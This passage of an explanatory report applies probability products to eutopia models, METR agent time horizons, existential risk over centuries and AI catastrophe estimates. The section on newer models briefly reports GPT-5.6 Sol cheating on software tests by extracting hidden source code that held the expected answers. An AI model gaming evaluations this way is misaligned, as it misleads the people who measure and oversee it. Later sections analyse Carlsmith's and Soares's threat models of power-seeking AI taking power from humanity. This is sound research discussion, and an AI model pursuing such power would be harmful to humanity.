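where $\bar{p}$ is the average value of p and Var(p) its variance. Suppose somebody is sure that the chance of a great future is 10%. The expression is then 0.09. If they instead see a 90% chance that p is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 91%, the average is still 10%, but the expression falls to 0.017 (own calculation). On the later essay's own guesses, this kind of uncertainty cuts the effect of work on Flourishing by about 60%. It cuts the effect of work on survival by less, so survival looks about twice as good by comparison as it did before. The advantage of 4.5 would shrink to a little over 2.

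On the other hand, a world that needs saving may be a bad one to inherit. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and Flourishing at 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and Flourishing at 1%. If people prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that they are in the badly run world. The future they save then has an expected value of 1.9%, compared with an average of 10% across the two worlds. MacAskill still claims only that the two kinds of work are of broadly similar priority, mainly because it is unclear how anyone could reliably improve the long-term future.

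A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* objected that the product model undermines its own practical lesson. If value is the product of very many factors, fixing one leaves the rest wrong, and the future might go from a ten-billionth of its potential to a billionth. The reader argued that more is at stake in worlds where people would get nearly everything right unless a disaster, such as a permanent dictatorship, prevented it. MacAskill replied that the objection holds with 100 factors but perhaps not with 5. With five uniform factors, perfecting one adds 3.1 percentage points to the expected value, which is small but not negligible. With a hundred, it adds less than one part in 10^30 (own calculation). He also suggested looking for work that improves all the factors together, or that matters most where a society already has all but one right.

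### Futures worse than nothing

Scores between 0 and 1 cannot describe a future that is worse than extinction, such as one in which humanity spreads great suffering across many planets. Letting every score run from −1 to 1 does not fix this serious gap in the model, because two negative scores would multiply to a positive one, so cruelty to animals could cancel out cruelty to people.

A better fix is to let only one factor be negative. If a future scores −0.4 for the quality of its lives and 0.5 for its size, its value is −0.2, and doubling its size makes it −0.4. This result is sensible, but it means that raising any of the other factors does harm whenever the quality is below zero.

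The same applies to survival. Suppose nine in ten surviving futures are worth 0.2 and the tenth is worth −1. Flourishing is then 0.18 − 0.10 = 8%, and survival is worth having. If two in ten are instead worth −1, Flourishing is 0.16 − 0.20 = −4%, and making survival more likely lowers the expected value of the future (own calculation). MacAskill explicitly assumes that Flourishing is positive, and says the series is mostly about improving good futures.

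He puts the emphasis there because he expects people to create bads such as suffering less often than they miss opportunities to create goods, though he would give bads between 4 and 10 times the weight of comparable goods. The goods and bads in a future cancel out when bads make up 20% of its contents at a weight of 4, or 9% at a weight of 10 (own calculation). He also thinks that risks of vast suffering are hard to reduce, but says he is far from certain that improving good futures should usually come first.

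### Moral views that are easier to satisfy

Someone might reject the product and hold that material abundance and personal freedom are enough for a mostly-great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such views "easygoing", and their second argument is that few plausible views are easygoing. It is based on how the greatest achievable value grows with the resources available, rather than on the product of factors.

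On a linear view, twice the resources can produce twice the value, without limit. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. The resources would also need to go to almost exactly the right use, because the best experiences may be far more valuable than ordinary good ones.

Whether a view with an upper limit on value is easier to satisfy largely depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilisations, then humanity's contribution covers only a tiny part of the value curve. Any smooth curve is almost straight over such a short stretch, so the view behaves like a linear one.

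The limit could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. If good and bad things are counted separately, each with its own limit, common-sense utopia around one star might reach half of the possible good. But one star's worth of bad things would reach half of the possible bad. One star's worth is about one part in 10 to the power 22 of a civilisation spread over every reachable star, so on this view the future could go well only if it had almost no flaws.

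The remaining views subtract the bad from the good first and then apply the limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that these views are easygoing but object to them on other grounds. On these views, a million galaxies of good lives and a million of equally bad ones would cancel out, so adding a single common-sense utopia around one star would turn a worthless future into a mostly-great one. If such a view limits how good the future can be but not how bad, it may also imply that extinction is preferable, because a small risk of something terrible outweighs everything else.

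A reader of the summary proposed avoiding the first problem by multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that rises ever more slowly. One happy star system would then hardly change the total for two million galaxies. The reply conceded this and credited the simplest version to the philosopher Yew-Kwang Ng. It also pointed out that the proposal must still be about the difference humanity makes, that it makes the value of one group depend on unrelated groups elsewhere, and that it would probably recommend near-term extinction. The reader agreed that these were important weaknesses.

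Suppose someone is unsure which view is right, and gives one-third credence to a linear view, on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, and two-thirds to views on which it is worth 0.8. Its average value is then 0.53, which makes it a mostly-great future. But this average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject that assumption. It implies that when astronomers discovered in the 1920s that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, the discovery cut the linear view's weight by the same factor. Their preferred methods give the linear view more influence, although they call such comparisons very thorny. The case against easy eutopia is therefore weaker for someone who doubts that the views can be compared at all.

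### Aiming at a narrow target

Mostly-great futures may be likely if people try to bring them about, even if they are a tiny share of what could happen without anyone trying. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers wanted to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, uses this example to warn against inferring that an outcome is improbable just because few possibilities would produce it. In the five-factor model, the uniform scores represent a world where nobody is trying to achieve a mostly-great future. If people's efforts kept every score between 0.8 and 1, uniformly distributed, the mean product would be 59%. If they did so for four factors and left the fifth to chance, it would be 33% (own calculation).

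People would have to agree on what to aim at, or compromise. According to the essay, agreement is unlikely to come by itself. People agree about health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal, and that agreement may end once a civilisation can pursue each goal to its limit. Similarly, two people who set out from the same spot are still close after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. If there are objective moral truths, people may find them strange and refuse to act on them. If there are none, people who reflect carefully from different starting points have little reason to reach the same view with the precision that a narrow target requires.

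Compromise looks more promising. If most people would be content with common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, they could leave the other galaxies to a minority who value scale, and both groups would get nearly everything they want. This works best when the groups want different things, because two groups that both want as many galaxies as possible have much less to trade. Threats could ruin the bargain, since a group might extort concessions by threatening to create something its rivals find horrifying. If bads weigh more than goods, carrying out even a few such threats could outweigh all the gains from trade. And if only a few people hold power, perhaps none of them will hold the right view and bargain for it.

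MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% after seeing some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then settled on a range of 5% to 10% after studying them further.

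## The same requirement met many times: long tasks and long periods

Some undertakings repeat a single requirement many times. Every line of a long proof has to be right, and a civilisation that lasts a million years has to survive each century. If each repetition has the same independent chance p, the chance that all n succeed is $p^n$. Setting this equal to a target q and taking logarithms gives the longest run with that reliability:

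$$n = \frac{\ln q}{\ln p}.$$

If each step has a 99% chance of success, the chance of completing every step without a failure falls to 50% after about ln(0.5)/ln(0.99) = 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, it falls to 50% after about 693 steps (own calculation).

| Chance of each step | Steps with 50% reliability | With 80% | With 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

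Moving from one row to the next raises the success rate per step by less than a percentage point but makes the task ten times longer. When errors are rare, ln(p) is almost exactly −(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length. Someone who looked only at the success rate per step would think progress had nearly stopped.

A task also takes less effort when it repeats one requirement than when it has many separate ones, because work on that requirement improves every repetition at once. In the earlier example, a hundred separate requirements reached their turning point after 461 units of effort, because each needed its own share. If p = 1 − e^(−x), where x is now the total effort, a task that repeats one requirement a hundred times reaches its turning point at ln(100), or 4.6 units, and one that repeats it a thousand times at 6.9 (own calculation).

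### Errors that lead to more errors

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant from step to step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by Akshit Sinha and colleagues, tested this on an artificial task with both standard language models and "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. The researchers supplied the knowledge and the plan, so that failures would come from carrying out the steps. According to the summary in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), earlier errors made the standard models more likely to err on later steps, while Qwen3 in thinking mode was still about as accurate at turn 100.

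Errors of this kind lower average accuracy without changing the chance of a perfect run. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of error until the first error, and a 10% chance after it. Averaged over all runs, accuracy falls from 99% on the first step to 93% on the hundredth. The chance of a perfect hundred-step run is still 36.6%, because the higher error rate affects only runs that have already failed. Multiplying the average accuracies would give only 1.2% (own calculation), the same mistake the analyst made by multiplying the three telescope specialists' answers.

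Later errors matter if an agent can repair its mistakes, as it often can on real tasks. If 1% of steps go wrong and the agent repairs 90% of those errors, only 0.1% of steps are fatal, and the length of task the agent completes half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. But *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that asking models to reconsider can spoil correct answers. If the checks also spoiled 0.1% of correct steps, that length would be 348 steps (own calculation).

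### A half-life for AI agents

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, measures AI agents by the time that skilled people need for the same tasks. An agent's 50% horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is then

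$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

Here h works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Dividing the task more finely doesn't change the formula's answer, so a 60-minute task is as hard as six 10-minute tasks in a row. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many essential subtasks and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

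He fitted this curve to METR's results for six agents on its first suite of 170 tasks. The curve has one adjustable number and fitted about as well as METR's own, which has two, though he did not compare them formally. METR tries to exclude tasks that split into independent pieces, such as a thousand one-hour maths problems, so the tasks are not simple repetitions of one step.

People did much better on long tasks than a constant rate of failure implies. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so a constant rate would give 25% at 3 hours, 6.25% at 6 and 0.4% at 12. Their success rate at 12 hours was above 20%. Ord's paper gives the prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, which understates the contrast. People may have done better because they corrected more of their mistakes, or because the graph mixes people of different ability.

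A constant failure rate also implies a long wait for reliable agents. The 99% horizon is about 1/69 as long as the 50% horizon, a gap of about six doublings. METR estimated at the time that horizons doubled every seven months, so Ord estimated that agents would take about four years to go from 50% to 99% success on tasks of a given length.

### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

Since ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322, a constant failure rate puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported shorter 80% horizons, between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon. The gap later widened for some models. The table uses METR's figures, with those for GPT-5 as relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The last column was calculated for this report.

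| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 93 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at least 5 h 09 min |

These figures are imprecise. A METR (2026) note on the limits of the method gave 1 hour 49 minutes as the bottom of the range for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon. Its writer had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Even at the bottom of that range, the predicted 80% horizon is 35 minutes (own calculation), which is longer than the measured 27 minutes, though that measurement is uncertain too.

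By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis of METR's data that used the Weibull curve,

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k},$$

where s sets the time scale. The hazard is the chance of failing in the next minute, given success so far. It is constant if k = 1 and falls during the task if k is below 1. The analysis put k below 1 for every model, at about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people.

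With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 15% of the 50% horizon (0.322 to the power 1/0.6), or 44 minutes for Opus 4.5. At four times the 50% horizon, an agent would succeed 20% of the time, instead of 6% with k = 1. Its 99% horizon would be about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon instead of 1/69 (own calculation). But METR's curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve and gave 99% horizons 20 times longer. Ord concluded that nobody really knows how long a task these agents can complete with 99% reliability.

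### Tasks of equal length and unequal difficulty

The hazard can appear to fall even if it is constant within every task, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The 50% horizon for the whole set is then 2.6 hours and the 80% horizon is 38 minutes. A single constant hazard with the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of 50 minutes (own calculation). As tasks get longer, a larger share of the successes comes from the easy half, so the average hazard among successful runs falls, even though agents don't make fewer mistakes as they go. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

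Tasks that take people a similar amount of time can differ in how likely a model is to complete them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every task had a 50% chance of success, all six runs of a task would have the same result only 3% of the time (own calculation).

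### How METR's curve affects the 80% horizon

METR fits the curve

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where β sets how steeply success falls with length. S is 80% when (t/h)^β = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is $4^{-1/\beta}$ times the 50% horizon. METR reads both horizons off this one curve, so anything that flattens it lowers the 80% horizon relative to the other. Varied difficulty does so, and so do inaccurate human times. If some tasks recorded at 30 minutes really take two hours, success at 30 minutes looks too low. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR lacked usable human measurements for 29% of its tasks and relied on an expert's value.

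METR also changed its fitting method in March 2026, when it corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that usually pulls a fitted slope toward zero. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites METR figures from that month that give Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes, in place of 59 and 15. The new 80% horizon is slightly longer than the 18 minutes that a constant hazard predicts (own calculation). The figures for Opus 4.5 in the table predate the correction.

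Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI, although METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Because difficulty changes so little in this range, a small error in the success rate can greatly change an estimated 80% horizon that falls within it, such as Opus 4.5's 27 minutes. They also confirmed that a curve with the same slope for every model predicts unseen results better than METR's separate slopes. With a common slope, the ratio between the two horizons would be the same for every model, so some of the variation in the table is probably noise.

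Jonas Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because they don't account for differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length. He estimated 0.8 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two people who work with METR replied that METR's curve already reflects these differences because it is fitted to all the tasks at each length. Moss accepted that he had misdescribed METR's method. One of the two had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, so even the direction of the error is in dispute.

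### What repeated runs show

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curve cannot show whether the hazard falls within a task. If β is below 1, the same curve could come from tasks with falling, constant or rising hazards, depending on how much the tasks vary. Running the same tasks more than once gives better evidence.

If every task has a constant hazard, two runs of a task are as likely to both succeed as one run of an equally demanding task that is twice as long. Across the whole set of tasks, the rate at which both runs of a two-hour task succeed should therefore match the success rate for single runs of four-hour tasks. If both runs succeed more often than that, the hazard rises over the course of a task.

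METR's description of GPT-5 allows a rough check. Suppose the chances of success on the third of tasks with mixed results are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then a single run succeeds half the time, and two runs at the same task both succeed 1/3 + 1/9 = 44% of the time. METR's curve for GPT-5 gives only 36% for tasks twice as long (own calculation), so the hazard seems to rise.

Zhao's fuller analysis found no model whose hazard clearly fell. For the five most capable models in METR's first data release, comparisons between runs from separate batches pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer release, they also did for three of the five models that allowed this comparison. But when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, the result was not clear for any of the ten most capable models.

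The method assumes that runs are independent and that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. Even if both assumptions hold, a hazard that appears to rise could mean that tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people. Settling this would require experiments that stop the same task at several lengths. For now, the wide gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is poor evidence that agents become more reliable during a task. The gap is also a reason not to apply one average step reliability to every task, since agents almost always succeed at some tasks and almost never at others.

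### Measurements of newer models

Longer horizons are harder to measure. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only five of the 228 tasks in the larger suite take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on the tests, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer (METR, 2026). Its estimated 50% horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

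METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week and that horizons double every 3.6 months. If this means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a constant hazard would put the 80% horizon at 13 hours, while the ratio between the two horizons first measured for Opus 4.5 would put it below four hours. At that faster pace, the 99% horizon would trail the 50% horizon by 22 months with a constant hazard, or by about three years with k = 0.6 (own calculation).

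### Surviving many centuries

The same formula applies to long periods, and to a succession of AI projects that all have to be safe. If the risk of extinction is r in each century, the chance of surviving N centuries is

$$(1-r)^N.$$

A risk of 1% per century leaves a 37% chance of surviving 100 centuries, and a risk of 0.1% leaves 90% (own calculation). The half-lives are 69 and 693 centuries, the same numbers as before.

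Over very long periods, even tiny risks add up. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of a 0.001% risk per thousand years, which leaves a chance of about 0.0045% of surviving a billion years. The risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million per thousand years for humanity to have an even chance of surviving that long (own calculation).

Even if the risk falls every century, the chance of surviving indefinitely is above zero only if the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite total. If the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each century, the total is 1, and the chance of surviving forever is 36%. If the risk is 10% in the first century, half of that in the second, a third of that first figure in the third and so on, the total grows without limit. The chance of survival then falls toward zero, from 59% after 100 centuries to 19% after ten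 million (own calculation).

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who put enormous value on preventing extinction often overlook how risk accumulates over time. *Summary*, an online digest of his paper *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, explains the difference between the risk in one century and the cumulative risk over many. A claim about cumulative risk can sound modest yet require the risk in every century to be very low. For example, even a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a billion years requires a constant risk below about one in 720,000 per century (own calculation).

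### The value of making this century safer

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, asks how much it is worth to reduce the risk in the present century alone. He starts with a simple model that, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a later version of the paper, comes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives has the same value v, the risk r never changes, and extinction ends all value. Before anyone reduces the risk, the expected value of the future is

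$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \cdots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

This is the chance of surviving the present century, 1 − r, multiplied by v/r, the expected value of this century and all later ones if humanity survives it. Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr, so the gain is

$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv.$$

Halving this century's risk r gains half a century whatever the size of r, because r cancels out. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries on average, and halving a 1% risk adds half a point to the chance of a future worth a hundred. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth no more than one century of existence at its present value.

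If people reduce the risk by a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed fraction, their work is less valuable when the risk is high. Removing one point is worth 0.01v/r, which is 5 years of existence when the risk r is 20% per century and 50 years when it is 2% (own calculation). The institute's summary says generally that the case for reducing the risk is stronger when the risk is lower. A post on Oxford's blog Practical Ethics applies this to longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority. Many longtermists think the risk is high, and this belief may weaken their case for reducing it.

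### A dangerous period that ends

The main reply is that humanity may be passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall and stay low. If so, getting through this century would open up a very long future. The table shows how the value of halving a 20% risk this century, measured in centuries of present value, depends on when the danger ends (own calculation).

| How long the 20% risk lasts | 1% risk per century afterwards | 0.01% risk per century afterwards |
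|---|---|---|
| This century only | 10 | 1,000 |
| Five more centuries | 3.6 | 328 |
| Twenty more centuries | 0.6 | 12 |
| Forever | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The largest gains require both a short period of danger and a very low risk afterwards. If the danger lasts twenty more centuries, humanity has only a 1.2% chance of surviving it, so saving humanity from this century's danger rarely leads to the safe period. If the later risk is 1% per century, the safe period lasts only about a hundred centuries on average.

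Thorstad thinks that the time of perils is the only promising way to hold both that the present risk is high and that reducing it is enormously valuable. But he doubts that the risk will fall soon enough and far enough, and he considers the arguments that don't appeal to AI too weak to show that it will. The remaining arguments treat AI as both the main danger and the reason for later safety, for instance because a trustworthy and very capable system could guard against other threats. They work only if the risk stays low for thousands of centuries, which requires much more than surviving the arrival of AI.

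The assumption that every century has the same value may also be wrong. A reader of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggested that value would grow along an S-shaped curve, as civilisation expanded and then ran out of room. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century. If each later century were worth ten times as much as this one, halving this century's risk would be worth 4.1 times the value of this century, compared with 0.5 times if all centuries were worth the same (own calculation). The gain could be far larger if humanity settled many galaxies, but humanity would have to survive the constant risk long enough to do so.

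### Uncertainty about the risk itself

Another reply is that nobody knows the risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give a very high or very low probability to surviving a billion years. It also compares two estimates of a constant risk. The economist Nicholas Stern put it at 0.1% a year, and Yew-Kwang Ng thought this was at least ten times too high.

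Suppose the two estimates are equally likely to be right and Ng's is 0.01% a year. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is then either 0.005% or 36.8%, an average of 18.4%. A constant risk equal to the average of the two estimates, 0.055% a year, would give only 0.4% (own calculation). As with easy and hard tasks, a mixture of constant risks looks like a risk that falls over time.

How much this affects Thorstad's result depends on the kind of work people do. Suppose a project lowers this century's risk by a tenth of a percentage point, perhaps by eliminating one danger. It is worth about one year of existence on Stern's estimate and ten on Ng's (own calculation), so most of its expected value comes from the chance that Ng is right. If the project instead cuts this century's total risk by a fraction f, it is worth fv on either estimate, so uncertainty about the size of a constant risk doesn't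 affect its value.

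## How the reasoning is used in estimates of AI catastrophe

Forecasters can't calculate the risk of an AI catastrophe from past cases, so they often break it into parts and combine their guesses about each. Two well-known estimates made this way differ widely. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, listed six things that must all happen for a catastrophe, and put the risk by 2070 at about 5%. In 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and put the risk above 90%. The difference comes almost entirely from the probabilities they assigned to the items. The choice of list contributes little, even though multiplying many probabilities tends to give a small result.

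### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. The table gives his probability for each premise, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The last column is this report's own calculation.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | All premises so far |
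|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
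| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure comes from his forecast of AI progress. On the second, he thought planning and awareness would be useful for many tasks, but collections of narrow systems might be enough. He was especially unsure about the third, because testing might expose most of the dangerous systems and companies would have reasons not to release them. If the first three premises hold, somebody will probably be tempted to release an unsafe system, so he judged the fourth more likely than not. But a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he thought the world might still respond in time to prevent the fifth.

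He asked readers not to put too much weight on these numbers. When he tried low and high guesses for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10%, double the original. Fairly small changes would produce this increase, since raising each of the first five probabilities by a seventh, or between 6 and 11 percentage points, gives 10% (own calculation).

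### Soares's list

Soares believed that humanity had to hit a narrow target to survive, and he thought people misunderstood him as saying that catastrophe was the narrow target. He listed 16 things that must go right, in three groups, and said the list was incomplete.

- The state of the world: there is some way to use an early, controllable AGI to protect the world. At least one leading organisation knows of it and accepts it. Such an organisation has enough time to build, align and deploy its system. No government gets in the way.
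- Technical work: alignment researchers exist and strongly influence how AGI is built. They notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. They work productively. Either the work can be shared out or needs few steps in sequence, or they have a lot of time. They can do much of it without an AGI to study, or the world waits for them to finish.
- Life inside the organisation: the teams that first have AGI care about alignment in the right way. Managers can tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure. Staff can spot warning signs. Those staff have enough influence to act. The team doesn't break up and spread the technology. It doesn't leak the technology in any other way. It doesn't leak the insights that give it a lead over its rivals.

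He left out deliberate misuse of AI because he was fairly hopeful about any group that managed all of this. He gave no probability for any item, so his figure of over 90% does not come from multiplying probabilities. The length of the list alone does not determine the chance of survival. If the 16 items were independent, a 10% chance of survival would correspond to an 87% chance of success on each. At 99% each, the chance of survival would be 85%, and at 50% each it would be one in 65,536 (own calculation).

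### One event in either form

An appendix to Carlsmith's report restates his six premises as six ways to avoid a catastrophe. There is a 35% chance that the first premise is false, a 13% chance that the first holds but the second fails, and a 31.2% chance that the first two hold but the third fails. The chances that the fourth, fifth or sixth premise is the first to fail are 7.3%, 8.1% and 0.3%. The six chances add up to 94.9%, which is 100% minus the 5.1% in the table (own calculation).

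Survival can also be described as a list of things that must all go right. To avoid this kind of catastrophe until 2070, humanity must avoid it in each of the five decades from 2021. A 94.9% chance overall then means about 99% for each decade, given survival so far (own calculation). Forecasters can describe any event as "conjunctive" or "disjunctive", so neither label indicates how likely catastrophe is.

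The form can still affect how an estimate feels. A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, the forum post that introduced the report, pointed out that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen, which the reader thought was a lot. Eli Lifland, who reviewed the report, thought that people who ask how a catastrophe might happen tend to picture one dangerous system or group of systems, and forget that safety requires every developer to avoid building one. He wanted forecasters to also ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. Carlsmith replied that this would bring in too many other questions, such as misuse, but agreed that the number of developers mattered.

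The form of the argument does little to determine the estimate, as Soares shows in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He put his own probabilities into a three-premise version from the appendix of Carlsmith's report, in which catastrophe still requires every premise to be true.

| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
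| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| Deployed unsafe systems cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| All three | 4.6% | 77% |

Soares thought 77% was a bit low, partly because he had made the estimates quickly and partly because some catastrophes would not fit the premises. His main hope was that AGI would take longer than he expected.

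A shared list helps show where people disagree. If Carlsmith adopted only Soares's first figure, his estimate would rise from 4.6% to 6.0%. Adopting only the second would raise it to 12.4%, and only the third to 21.6% (own calculation). The largest disagreement is therefore about what happens once unsafe systems are in use, and arguing about when AGI will arrive would do little to resolve it.

The three-premise version also exposes a small inconsistency. Whenever all six original premises are true, the three premises are too, so the shorter version should give at least as high a risk, but it gives 4.6% and the longer one gives 5.1%. Raising the probability of the last of the three premises from 20% to 23% would remove the conflict (own calculation). The gap is far smaller than Carlsmith's own uncertainty, but finding this kind of error requires a second decomposition.

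Other reviewers' estimates varied even more. Thorstad gave the third premise a 0.1% chance and the fifth 0.5%, for an overall risk of 0.00002%. Lifland's answers multiplied to 30% and Daniel Kokotajlo's to 44%, but Kokotajlo put the overall risk at 65% and worried that splitting the argument into stages had biased the result. His answers to the separate questions were too low for his overall view, unless about a third of the risk came from catastrophes that the six premises don't cover (own calculation).

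A group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, showed a similar gap at much lower levels of risk. They gave the last three premises chances of 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.5% (own calculation). Even if the first three premises were certain, the risk from all six could not exceed 0.5%, yet the group's direct estimate of the overall risk was 1%. The product and the direct answer can therefore differ by a factor of two or more, though this does not prove that any individual was inconsistent, because figures that summarise many people's answers need not multiply exactly.

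### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls the error that worried Kokotajlo the multiple stage fallacy. An online reference article, *Multiple stage fallacy*, illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, and so at most about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%.

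Yudkowsky sees three problems in arguments of this kind. First, each probability should assume success at all the earlier stages, but even people who know this find it hard, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds much less than seeing one. Second, some stages may be optional. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump avoided one by winning enough delegates beforehand. Third, people avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely. Anyone who wants a low figure will also be tempted to add stages.

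Trump's victory does not prove that 2% was wrong, because unlikely things sometimes happen. The more telling mistake was to give him only a 50% chance at each late stage even if he had passed the early ones. Suppose there was a 10% chance that his support was solid, giving him a 95% chance at every stage, and a 90% chance that it was fragile, giving him 45%. Before the first stage, his chance of passing any given stage is then 50%. But his chance of passing all six is 8.1%, five times the 1.6% found by multiplying six 50% chances, and after four successes his chance of passing the last two is 68% (own calculation). A forecaster could therefore have been right both to doubt him in August and to expect him to win in March.

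Silver's example concerns a single forecast, and Yudkowsky's other main example is disputed. It was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities did assume success at the earlier stages, as a footnote had explained, and that he knew of no other route to revival likely enough to matter. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided beforehand how high the estimate would have to be for him to sign up. He accepted one criticism of an earlier version, which listed so many kinds of unspecified failure that their combined chance was 75%.

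Kaufman also defended the method in general. Businesses use it to predict how many people who see an advertisement will visit a website, start an order and pay, and he said that such estimates did much better than a single overall guess. This is weak support for using the method to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, because a business can measure what share of customers completes each step, while nobody has such data for the steps to a catastrophe. Two disputed examples are also too few to show that the method usually fails.

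### Splitting one requirement into five

Suppose a plan needs a treaty that takes effect only if five governments all approve it. Each has a 60% chance of approving, but all five respond to the same international mood, so if one approves, the others are more likely to as well. The middle columns of the table give the correct calculation, and the last column treats the decisions as independent (own calculation).

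| Government | Chance, given earlier approvals | All so far | All so far, using 60% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Second | 80% | 48% | 36% |
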